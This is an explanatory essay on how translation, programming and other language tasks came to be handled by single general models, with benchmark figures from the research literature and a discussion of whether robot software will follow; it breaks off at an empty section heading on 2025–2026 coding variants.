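# The merging of language tasks into single general models, and whether robotics will follow

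## How one model came to do many language tasks

A language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Until about 2020, such networks were mostly components of larger systems. A company that wanted translation, grammar correction and automatic sorting of customer complaints built or bought three products, each with its own training data. By the end of 2022, one model could do all of that on request, along with some programming and school mathematics, and ChatGPT had made such a model available to the public. Several robotics companies now say that one model will similarly run many kinds of robot on many kinds of job. Judging that claim requires knowing how language tasks came to share one model and how a robot's software differs from translation software.

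### Pipelines and specialist models

Language software of the 2010s was usually a pipeline, a chain of separately built programs that each did one step of a task. In a service that booked restaurant tables by text message, for example, one program split the customer's sentence into words and labelled them. Another, the dialogue state tracker, recorded what the customer wanted, using a list of foods, dates, times and addresses that engineers had fixed beforehand. Further programs looked up the restaurant and put the result into a prepared reply. Factual questions went through a chain too. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, describe the normal method of the time, in which a search system found relevant passages and a separate model generated an answer from them. A mistake early in such a chain spoiled every later step,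 and the parts were of little use for other tasks, since a tracker built for restaurants, for instance, had no way to record a request for a train ticket.

Pretraining changed how engineers made the parts. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, a network learns from a large amount of ordinary text that nobody has labelled for any particular task. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller set of examples, changing its weights (also called parameters), the adjustable numbers that determine its output. BERT, which Google published in 2018, made this two-step method standard. In pretraining, BERT learned to fill in words missing from a passage.

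Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, measured how much pretraining improves a model's performance. Their baseline network averaged 53.0 without pretraining and 71.4 with it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight reading and reasoning tests scored out of 100. Pretraining added almost nothing to English-to-French translation, because example sentences were already plentiful.

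All this still left one model per task, partly because of BERT's design. BERT outputs either one prediction for each word or one for the whole passage, which is enough to classify a review as favourable or mark the answer in a paragraph, but not to produce a translation or a summary. The other reason was that fine-tuning required a separate set of examples for each task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and produced a separate copy of the weights each time. The result was a specialist model for one task or a narrow group of tasks. Brown and colleagues added that a large network fitted to a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental regularities in them, so a high benchmark score may overstate how well the network does the underlying task. They also pointed out that people mostly manage with a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

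### Every task as text

A classifier outputs a label, a translator outputs a sentence, and a system that rates how similar two sentences are outputs a number, so each needed its own final layers and often its own training objective. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by rewriting ten tasks as question answering. Every example in its collection, decaNLP, has a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence, the question is what its German translation is, and the answer is the German sentence. For sentiment, the context is a film review and the answer is "positive" or "negative". For restaurant booking, the question is what has changed in the customer's request. Because the task description was now part of the input, a single network with no task-specific parts could train on all ten tasks.

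It did so with mixed success. The network scored 25.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, when trained on translation alone, but 16.1 when trained on all the tasks together. Its score for converting questions into database queries fell from 72.6 to 62.0. Researchers call it negative transfer when training on one task worsens performance on another. Relation extraction (finding, say, the illustrator of a named book) showed ordinary transfer, where the other training helps, and rose from 15.6 to 28.0. Across the ten tasks, the separately trained networks scored a total of about 586 points out of 1,000. The best joint network, which trained on question answering before the rest, scored 572. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of separate networks, since somebody has to pick the right one for each question, and together they need ten times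 as many weights.

Raffel and colleagues, at Google, simplified the format further. Their model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output, and a short prefix names the task. The input "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." To classify whether one sentence follows from another, the model writes "entailment" or one of two other labels. Raffel and colleagues even turned the similarity ratings, from 1 to 5, into text by rounding them to the nearest 0.2 and training the model to write characters such as "2.6". The model could still answer "hamburger" when only three labels are valid. Raffel and colleagues decided to count any such answer as wrong, but they never observed one.

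The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a piece of one), scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, close to the human score of 89.8. But those results came from copies of T5 fine-tuned for particular benchmarks. When Raffel and colleagues trained the smaller baseline model on a mixture of all the tasks, without further fine-tuning, it did worse on most of them than separately fine-tuned copies did. It scored 67.3 against their 71.4 on SuperGLUE, and 36.3 against 39.8 on English-to-French translation. By the end of 2019, language tasks could share a format, an architecture and a training procedure, but sharing weights still reduced accuracy.

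### Predicting the next token

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, did without the task-specific copies. Its only training exercise was to predict the next token of a text. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of a passage, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. A probability of one half for the right token gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already includes the correct next token.

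The network had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and could take in 2,048 tokens at once. It trained on 300 billion tokens from these sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl, filtered) | 410 billion | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit (WebText2) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% |
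| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

Brown and colleagues favoured text they thought better written, so each source's share of the training text was not proportional to its size. They trained the network on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the web pages.

To give GPT-3 a task, a user writes a prompt, which is simply the beginning of a text for the network to continue. One of the tests in the paper asks for a word that has had stray symbols pushed in between its letters. With no examples, one example and several, a prompt for it looks like this (the last line is an item from the paper, the rest is illustrative):

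```
NO EXAMPLES
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =

ONE EXAMPLE
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
b!r.i/d g!e = bridge
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =

SEVERAL EXAMPLES
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
b!r.i/d g!e = bridge
m/a.r!k e.t = market
w.i!n/t e!r = winter
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

GPT-3 got 8 percent of such words right with no examples, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred. The improvement came from in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples placed in the input, with no change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues left open whether the network learns something new from the examples or only recognises a pattern it met in training, though a puzzle this artificial is unlikely to have come up often on the web.

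In 2020, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, using a single set of weights and 32 examples of each task in the prompt. This was slightly above the 69.0 scored by a large version of BERT, a 2018 model, after fine-tuning on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples, but far below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3's scores varied widely by task. It scored 92.0 on choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, within three points of the best specialist system, but 49.4 on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is about chance level. A bug had also left some test questions in the training text, and retraining was too expensive, although Brown and colleagues estimated that the effect on most scores was small. Later models have long since surpassed these results.

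### Instructions and human feedback

GPT-3 performed much worse when the prompt contained an instruction but no examples. A network trained to continue web pages may follow a request with any text that could come next on a web page, such as another request. Instruction tuning was one remedy. Researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, hoping it would also follow instructions for other tasks.

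Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried this at Google on a 137-billion-parameter model. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve groups by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset, most of them different wordings of the same request. They left one whole group out of training at a time, so that a model tested on logical inference, for example, had not been trained on any inference datasets. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples. Wei and colleagues also checked whether training on many tasks would have been enough without instructions. They repeated the tuning with bare inputs and outputs, and again with only the dataset's name in front. Both versions did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so the instructions themselves accounted for some of the improvement.

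In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the forty or so training tasks used up their capacity. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) complicates this finding with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model built from T5. The training improved its performance on every held-out dataset in the main comparison, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of eleven at about a sixteenth of the size. T0 differed from FLAN in architecture and pretraining, and its prompts came from 36 volunteers at 24 institutions, who were encouraged to vary the style. The minimum size at which instruction tuning helps, if there is one, probably depends on choices like these.

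Both projects drew on academic datasets, and customers turned out to want other things. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models. Some 46 percent asked for a piece of writing of some kind, and only 3.5 percent for a classification. For an open-ended request there is no answer key, so Ouyang and colleagues used human judgement as the training signal, in three steps:

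1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was the model they fine-tuned on these demonstrations.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any output a single score that predicts which one a person would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model produced outputs for another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, shifted its weights towards outputs the reward model scored highly.

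The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons between models of equal size, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections did poorly on these requests. The contractors preferred them to a common reference model in 30 and 27 percent of comparisons, respectively, compared with 73 percent for InstructGPT.

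InstructGPT also followed some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, though its feedback data contained very little of either. Its scores on several academic tests, including French-to-English translation, at first fell below GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-token training back in. The preference judgments came from 40 contractors, so "preferred" means preferred by them and by people much like them.

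OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its training closely followed InstructGPT's, but also used example conversations in which trainers wrote both sides. ChatGPT mainly changed how people used such a model. Earlier messages stayed in the model's input, so a user could answer a poor draft with "shorter, and less formal" instead of composing a better prompt. The service was a free web page that required no programming. Through it, a very large audience learned that GPT-3's successors were general models, each using one set of weights for many tasks. The broader term "foundation model", which also covers BERT and T5, refers to any model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses.

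### Scaling laws

A measurement from four months before GPT-3 had given OpenAI reason to build something so large. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the next-token loss fell along a smooth curve. Such a curve is a scaling law, a measured formula for how error falls as model size, data or computation grows. For model size, with plenty of text available, theirs reads

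$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8\times 10^{13}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. At 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.30. At 175 billion it gives 1.60. Converted back into probabilities, that means the network typically gives the right token about 20 percent instead of 10. A model more than a hundred times larger is, in this sense, twice as good at guessing the next piece of a word.

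Larger models seemed worthwhile partly because small improvements in prediction sometimes came with large improvements on tasks. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, while the full model nearly always got them right. The smooth decline in loss did not predict this jump.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computation should go into larger networks and comparatively little into more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of more than 400 training runs, found instead that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Its test model, Chinchilla, used the same computation as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters rather than 280 billion and four times the data. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. The resulting rule of thumb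 is about 20 tokens per parameter; GPT-3 had fewer than two. Developers now often deliberately go far beyond this ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a small model with a long training run is cheaper to use.

Scaling laws have been better guides to dividing a budget than to forecasting an exact result. A common form, set out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is $L = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is size, data or computation, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting a curve to past runs, and the fit can be inaccurate. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found errors in one set of Chinchilla's published constants, though its corrected fit supports the advice to grow size and data together. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic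 System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula also becomes less accurate as new runs grow larger than those used to fit it. Laboratories can still use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much a larger run would lower the loss before paying for it.

### The robot's pipeline

A robot that clears a table normally uses a pipeline too. Perception turns camera images into a list of objects, such as mugs and plates, with rough positions. State estimation combines those detections with readings from the robot's joints, all of them noisy, into a best guess of where everything is, including the arm. Planning chooses the order of steps and a collision-free path for the hand. Control converts the path into motor commands and corrects them many times a second as the arm drifts off the path.

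Each stage depends on something an engineer prepared. *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual requirements: a map to plan a route, a mathematical description of the robot's motion to control it, and predefined object categories and rules to decide what to do. Engineers often make these for a single environment or task and have to rebuild them when something changes, much as the restaurant tracker needed a new list before it could sell train tickets.

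A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns observations into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train a network to turn sensor readings directly into commands. Training a network this way removes the need for some of the prepared models, but Hu and colleagues note that such networks have often failed in new places and on new tasks. A policy also has to suit an embodiment, a particular robot body with its joints, hands and sensors. A command that closes a two-fingered gripper has no obvious meaning for a five-fingered hand, and none at all for a four-legged robot without hands.

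Hu and colleagues write a foundation model for robotics as a function,

$$f(x_t, c) \rightarrow y_t$$

where $x_t$ is what the sensors report at time $t$, $c$ is the context, such as an instruction or a description of the body, and $y_t$ is the output. The definition is generous about $y_t$. It may be a motor command, but it may also be a target position for the hand or a list of steps in words, in which case other software has to carry the steps out, and researchers often simply assume that it will. A model can therefore meet this definition and leave most of the old pipeline in place.

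A robotics equivalent of GPT-3's successors would have to meet a stricter standard than they do. A single set of weights would have to turn camera images, joint readings and a spoken or written request into commands the robot can execute. It would have to do this for many robot bodies and in rooms absent from the training data. It would also have to produce each command before the situation changed, and respond to unexpected events, such as a mug slipping.

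In *Foundation Models for Robotics*, slides for a 2023 control conference, the Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh asked what it would take for robotics to change as language processing had. How to train a general model for robots was still far from settled. Sadigh also gave the sceptics' reply that control is much harder than predicting the next word, and that a continuous world might demand unlimited data. The slides list open questions about data, including whether to use videos of people, simulation, or robots that gather their own experience. They offer two candidates for the pretraining exercise, reconstructing the missing parts of a picture and matching pictures to language, neither of which requires the network to predict an action.

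## Machine translation

Machine translation merged into general models in two steps. Engineers first built single networks that could translate between many languages but do nothing else. General models then learned to translate along with their other tasks, and by 2025 the best of them translated better than nearly every dedicated system.

### One network for many languages

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s learned from parallel text (sentences paired with their human translations), and each network normally handled one language pair in one direction. Google Translate supported over 100 languages, so covering every pair in both directions would have taken about 10,000 networks. Translating only into and out of English still required more than 200. A service typically translated Portuguese into Spanish by way of English, which took twice as long and could add errors at both steps.

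Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, replaced the separate networks with a single one by changing only the data. They put a marker for the target language in front of every source sentence. For example, the training data paired the Spanish marker and "Hello, how are you?" with "Hola, ¿cómo estás?" All the languages shared one set of weights and a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces. The input did not name the source language, because the sentence nearly always made it clear.

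Twelve separate networks, each translating one of Google's language pairs, had 3 billion parameters in total. A single network shared by all twelve pairs had 255 million, the same as one of the separate networks, and its BLEU scores were 5.6 percent lower on average. Enlarging it to 650 million parameters cut the loss to 2.5 percent. Training the shared network took about a twelfth of the computation. Results varied by language pair. Even in the largest version, English-to-Korean scores fell from 19.8 to 18.3, while English-to-Spanish scores rose slightly.

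The shared network could also translate between languages that never appeared together in its training data. Johnson and colleagues trained one on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish text, in both directions, then gave it Portuguese sentences with the marker for Spanish. This "zero-shot" translation scored 24.8 BLEU, compared with 30.9 for two ordinary networks translating through English. The gap was wider for less related languages. From Spanish to Japanese, zero-shot translation scored 9.1 and translation through English scored 18.0. The shared network was more useful as a starting point for further training. After brief training on some Portuguese–Spanish text, it reached 31.8, slightly above a specialist network trained on about ten times as much of that text.

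Johnson and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity as it translated 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean. The activity grouped by meaning more than by language, which suggests that the network had learned a representation partly shared across languages. The pattern was less clear in other networks, where activity for some language pairs occupied a separate region.

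### Gains for rare languages, losses for common ones

Three years later, another Google team tried the same approach on 102 languages, each paired with English. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, had 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, but the best-supplied language had about 2 billion and the worst about 35,000. If a network trains on such data as it comes, it hardly ever sees the rare languages. If every language appears equally often, the common ones lose out. Arivazhagan and colleagues controlled the balance with one number, $T$, which sets how often language $l$ comes up in training:

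$$p_l \propto D_l^{1/T}$$

Here $D_l$ is the number of sentence pairs for that language. With $T=1$, the largest language comes up some 57,000 times as often as the smallest. With $T=5$ the ratio is about nine to one, and with $T=100$ the two are nearly equal. The middle setting was the best compromise, and it gave these average BLEU scores:

| | 25 languages with most data | 52 in between | 25 with least data |
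|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | |
| Separate networks | 37.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| One network, both directions | 33.9 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| One network, into English only | 36.6 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| **Out of English** | | | |
| Separate networks | 29.3 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| One network, both directions | 28.0 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| One network, out of English only | 28.8 | 17.3 | 13.0 |

Rare languages gained a lot when translated into English, but only about a point when translated from English. Translating into English trains the same skill, writing English, whatever the source language. When translating from English, each target language is closer to a separate task. This difference is relevant to robots because different bodies need different commands, so their outputs vary as well as their inputs.

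Negative transfer hurt the common languages, and it grew worse as Arivazhagan and colleagues went from 10 languages to 102. A bigger network largely removed the problem. With 1.3 billion parameters instead of 400 million, and many more layers, the shared network was slower to run but translated out of English better than the separate networks in all three groups. Using the extra parameters for wider layers instead helped much less, and it lowered the score for the rarest languages.

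### Translation without a translation system

GPT-3 was not built to translate. About 93 percent of the words in its training text were English, and nobody had assembled parallel text for it. Brown and colleagues found that, with example translations in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.5 BLEU from Romanian into English, against 39.9 for the best dedicated system. In the opposite direction it scored 21.0 against 38.5. From French into English it beat the dedicated system, 39.2 to 35.0. It wrote English very well and other languages less well, as one would expect from its training data.

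Its successor, GPT-3.5, was more even. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023), a study by Microsoft researchers, compared it in 18 directions with Microsoft Translator and with the top systems from the competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The main measure was COMET-22, a network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. By this measure, GPT-3.5 narrowly beat both rivals from German and Chinese into English and from English into Chinese. It trailed the WMT winner by 2.5 points from English into Russian. From English into Icelandic, its best score was 77.9, against 86.8 for the winner and 84.3 for Microsoft Translator. It was also well behind the winner from English into Hausa, a major West African language.

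From Chinese into English, the ranking depended on the measure. GPT-3.5 had the higher COMET-22 score but only 25.0 BLEU, against 33.5 for the WMT winner. BLEU counts wording shared with one human translation, and Hendy and colleagues found that Chinese news reports often begin with stock phrases. A system trained on plenty of parallel news can reproduce the expected English for these, while GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary English news prose and lost points for it. Translating German in blocks of 16 sentences rather than one at a time raised GPT-3.5's BLEU score from 30.9 to 33.1, almost the winner's 33.4.

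### Human judgements in 2025

By 2025, WMT had become largely a contest between general models and their descendants. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report human judgements for 16 language pairs, on texts that the organisers had mostly picked for being hard to translate. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The organisers also entered three public translation services without naming them, and one of these, "Online-B", ranked high enough in several languages to get human scores:

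| English into | Human translators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Online-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 67.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 51.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 1.7 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, came first or tied for first among the machine systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs. One exception was Egyptian Arabic, where many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. The other was English into Chinese, which a fine-tuned model called Algharb won with 88.4 points to Gemini's 83.8. Algharb's developers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, a general model from Alibaba, and Algharb also beat the untuned 235-billion-parameter version.

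Human translators still clearly beat every machine in five language pairs, including those with Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. In most of the others, Gemini matched or beat them. The human versions came from agencies working to an ordinary brief, without the checking that a published book or sworn translation would get, which makes Gemini's results less impressive. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, but the four annotators agreed with each other only weakly, and the results are almost no help in judging which is better. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine output for Maasai largely unusable, and much of it was in Swahili.

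Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialist translation model with 7 billion parameters, led the automatic ranking in every language pair but one, but it fell behind Gemini in most of the human rankings. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this is because its developers used similar automatic scores as the reward in training.

### Newer models

The same caution applies to figures for more recent models. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan team tested its own specialist translation model against several general models and commercial services on texts from WMT's 2026 competition, using other language models as judges. On the main scale, out of 100, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.6, GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5, Tencent's specialist 85.6 and Microsoft Translator 66.5. The two general models, unlike the specialist, wrote out some reasoning before translating. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges, so its first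 place is weak evidence of its quality. With a different judge, the four systems scored 83.5, 81.7, 81.1 and 67.0, in the same order. On that scale the specialist was close to the two general models, while Microsoft Translator was still far behind.

General models also seem to have overcome much of their earlier weakness in less common languages. On Tencent's main scale, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.8 for 64 of these languages paired with English, while Microsoft Translator scored 79.4. Automatic judges are less reliable for these languages than for German or Chinese, and Kocmi and colleagues declined to use them for Bhojpuri and Maasai.

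Where training data is very scarce, examples in the prompt can make up for some of it. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system for eleven languages that involved no training. A keyword search finds existing translations of similar sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller general model, receives them as examples. The system had the best BLEU score in 9 of the 19 tasks in a WMT competition for Indian languages. It uses a general model inside a small pipeline. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, built a more elaborate pipeline. They had language models write a series of candidate translations, with a prompt asking for refinements, and then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

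### What translation services run on

Commercial translation services have changed more slowly than the rankings. On 12 December 2025 Google announced that Google Translate was using Gemini for text, mainly to handle idioms and slang better, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* (2025). The Decoder's *Google's new live translation beta uses Gemini to preserve tone and rhythm* reported that the rollout began in the United States and India, for English and nearly 20 other languages. This was a small part of the service, which had supported over 100 languages in 2016. More Gemini features followed in February 2026, and Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a speech model for more than 70 languages. Google could be using versions of Gemini tuned for translation, so Google Translate may not run on the same weights as Google's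 chatbot. DeepL, its best-known competitor, announced in July 2024 that it was introducing its own large language model, built for translation and editing.

Hardly anyone entering WMT still trains a translation network from scratch. In 2025, all but one of the outside teams used generative language models, and 23 entries were made by further training an existing model, most often Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma. But the merging is only partial, because many users still get their translations from a specialist model, which is now usually a general model with extra training.

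Google made its open translation model, TranslateGemma, by fine-tuning the general model Gemma 3. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on an automatic measure where lower is better. From English into German, the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma scored 1.19 and Gemma 3 of the same size scored 1.63. The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma scored 1.36, better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It also beat that larger model in Czech, Bengali and Estonian, though only narrowly in Estonian.

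Cost is the main reason to keep specialist translation models. Translating the main WMT25 test set cost the organisers about $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned at length before answering, $32 with GPT-4.1, and $2.50 with the large Qwen 3 model. Tencent's specialist model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. In Tencent's own tests, it slightly outscored Qwen3.8-Max, a flagship general model, as long as Qwen3.8-Max did not reason first.

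## Programming

Programming has merged into general models twice. In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to make a separate coding model, then merged coding into its general models over the next two years. It released separate coding variants again in 2025 and merged those back in March 2026. Each of these coding models started as a general model, as most specialist translation models now do.

### Codex

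GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a description, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured the improvement from further training on code. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and had 159 gigabytes left after removing files that looked machine-generated. They trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this code and called the result Codex. A separate version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types.

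Chen and colleagues also wrote a test, HumanEval, with 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function with a short description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Software then runs the function on an average of 7.7 test cases, and the function must pass them all. Codex got about 90 percent of its attempts right when the problem was to add one to every number in a list. It got 17 percent right when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 percent when asked to undo a simple scrambling of letters.

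BLEU, the translation measure, is a poor substitute for running the programs, because two correct programs can share little wording. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores, many wrong programs scored higher than correct ones.

HumanEval scores use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them pass, the estimate is

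$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes five programs and two pass. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. Pass@1 is $2/5 = 0.4$. A simpler calculation, $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, treats the observed failure rate as exact and gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of the 164 problems and averaged the results across problems.

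With one attempt, Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts, Codex reached 70.2 percent, but that counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred programs passes, and someone without the tests would not know which one to keep. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, scored 37.7 percent with one attempt and 77.5 percent with a hundred. It solved 44.5 percent when the only program kept from each hundred was the one it had given the highest average probability per token. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a later open model with 33 billion parameters solved 79.9 percent with one attempt.

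A general model could learn some programming from a modest amount of code. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, trained on a dataset that was 8 percent GitHub code and solved about 11 percent of the HumanEval problems. A Codex model with a twentieth of the parameters did about as well, so concentrating the training on code made much more efficient use of a small network.

Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help Codex, since the problems are written in English. But starting from GPT-3's weights only made training faster and did not improve the final result, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from. Meta's developers built Code Llama from their general model Llama 2. According to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models*, they found that, for a given budget, further training of the general model beat training the same architecture on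 code alone. The two results are compatible because starting from a general model can help when the budget is fixed, even if the advantage disappears with enough training.

### From Codex to ChatGPT

OpenAI's strongest Codex model was code-davinci-002, released in 2022. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists its first-attempt score on HumanEval as 47.0 percent. OpenAI's documentation also listed it as a base of the GPT-3.5 series, trained on a blend of text and code. OpenAI built an instruction-following model, text-davinci-002, on top of it and fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the same series, so ChatGPT came from the same line as OpenAI's coding models. In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew the Codex models from general sale and told customers to use GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, for programming.

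Other developers kept making specialist coding models, including Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion tokens covering 87 programming languages, but even for this specialist model, 13 percent of the data was ordinary English and Chinese.

### Effects of code on other tasks

By then most developers were including code in the pretraining data of general models and increasing its share. Code made up 4.5 percent of Llama 2's training data and 17 percent of Llama 3's. Many believed that training on code improved a model's reasoning in general. The GPT-3.5 series could not show whether this was true, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

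Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran controlled comparisons, pretraining 64 models in all. In the main experiment every model had 470 million parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens, and only the amount and timing of the code varied. The scores below are averages over benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, relative to a model trained on text alone:

| First 200 billion tokens | Second 200 billion tokens | Change in reasoning score |
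|---|---|---|
| Half code, half text | Half code, half text | +3.2% |
| Half code, half text | Text, with 10% code | +8.2% |
| Code | Text, with 10% code | +8.8% |

The percentages are relative, so an 8 percent gain would raise a score of 50 to 54. On general knowledge questions, the model that began with half code and then moved to text beat the text-only model by about 4 percent and the model that stayed at half code by 22 percent. It is unclear how much starting with all code hurts general knowledge, because one passage in the paper puts the all-code start 21 percent behind the half-code start, while other figures imply a gap of about 4 percent.

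The model that stayed at half code was by far the best at programming, scoring 47 percent higher than the one that moved to text. Aryabumi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2.8 billion parameters and found the same pattern, with a larger trade-off between language and code. Code quality also mattered. Replacing web code with formally checked, machine-generated Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9 percent and programming scores by 44 percent.

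These models are small, and the results of other studies are less favourable. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that pretraining on code helped with tasks that require strictly structured output, but hurt performance on some tests of grammar and world knowledge. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared four versions of each of 14 models, which were untuned, fine-tuned on code, fine-tuned on text, and fine-tuned on both. A version fine-tuned on code, alone or with text, came first on 64 percent of natural-language tasks, but picking at random would give 50 percent because two of the four versions fit that description.

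Code probably helps other tasks a little if text still dominates the later part of training. Gains of a few percent are a reason to include code in a general model, but they are too small to explain why general models replaced separate coding models. A better explanation may be that a moderate amount of code does little harm.

### The coding variants of 2025 and 2026

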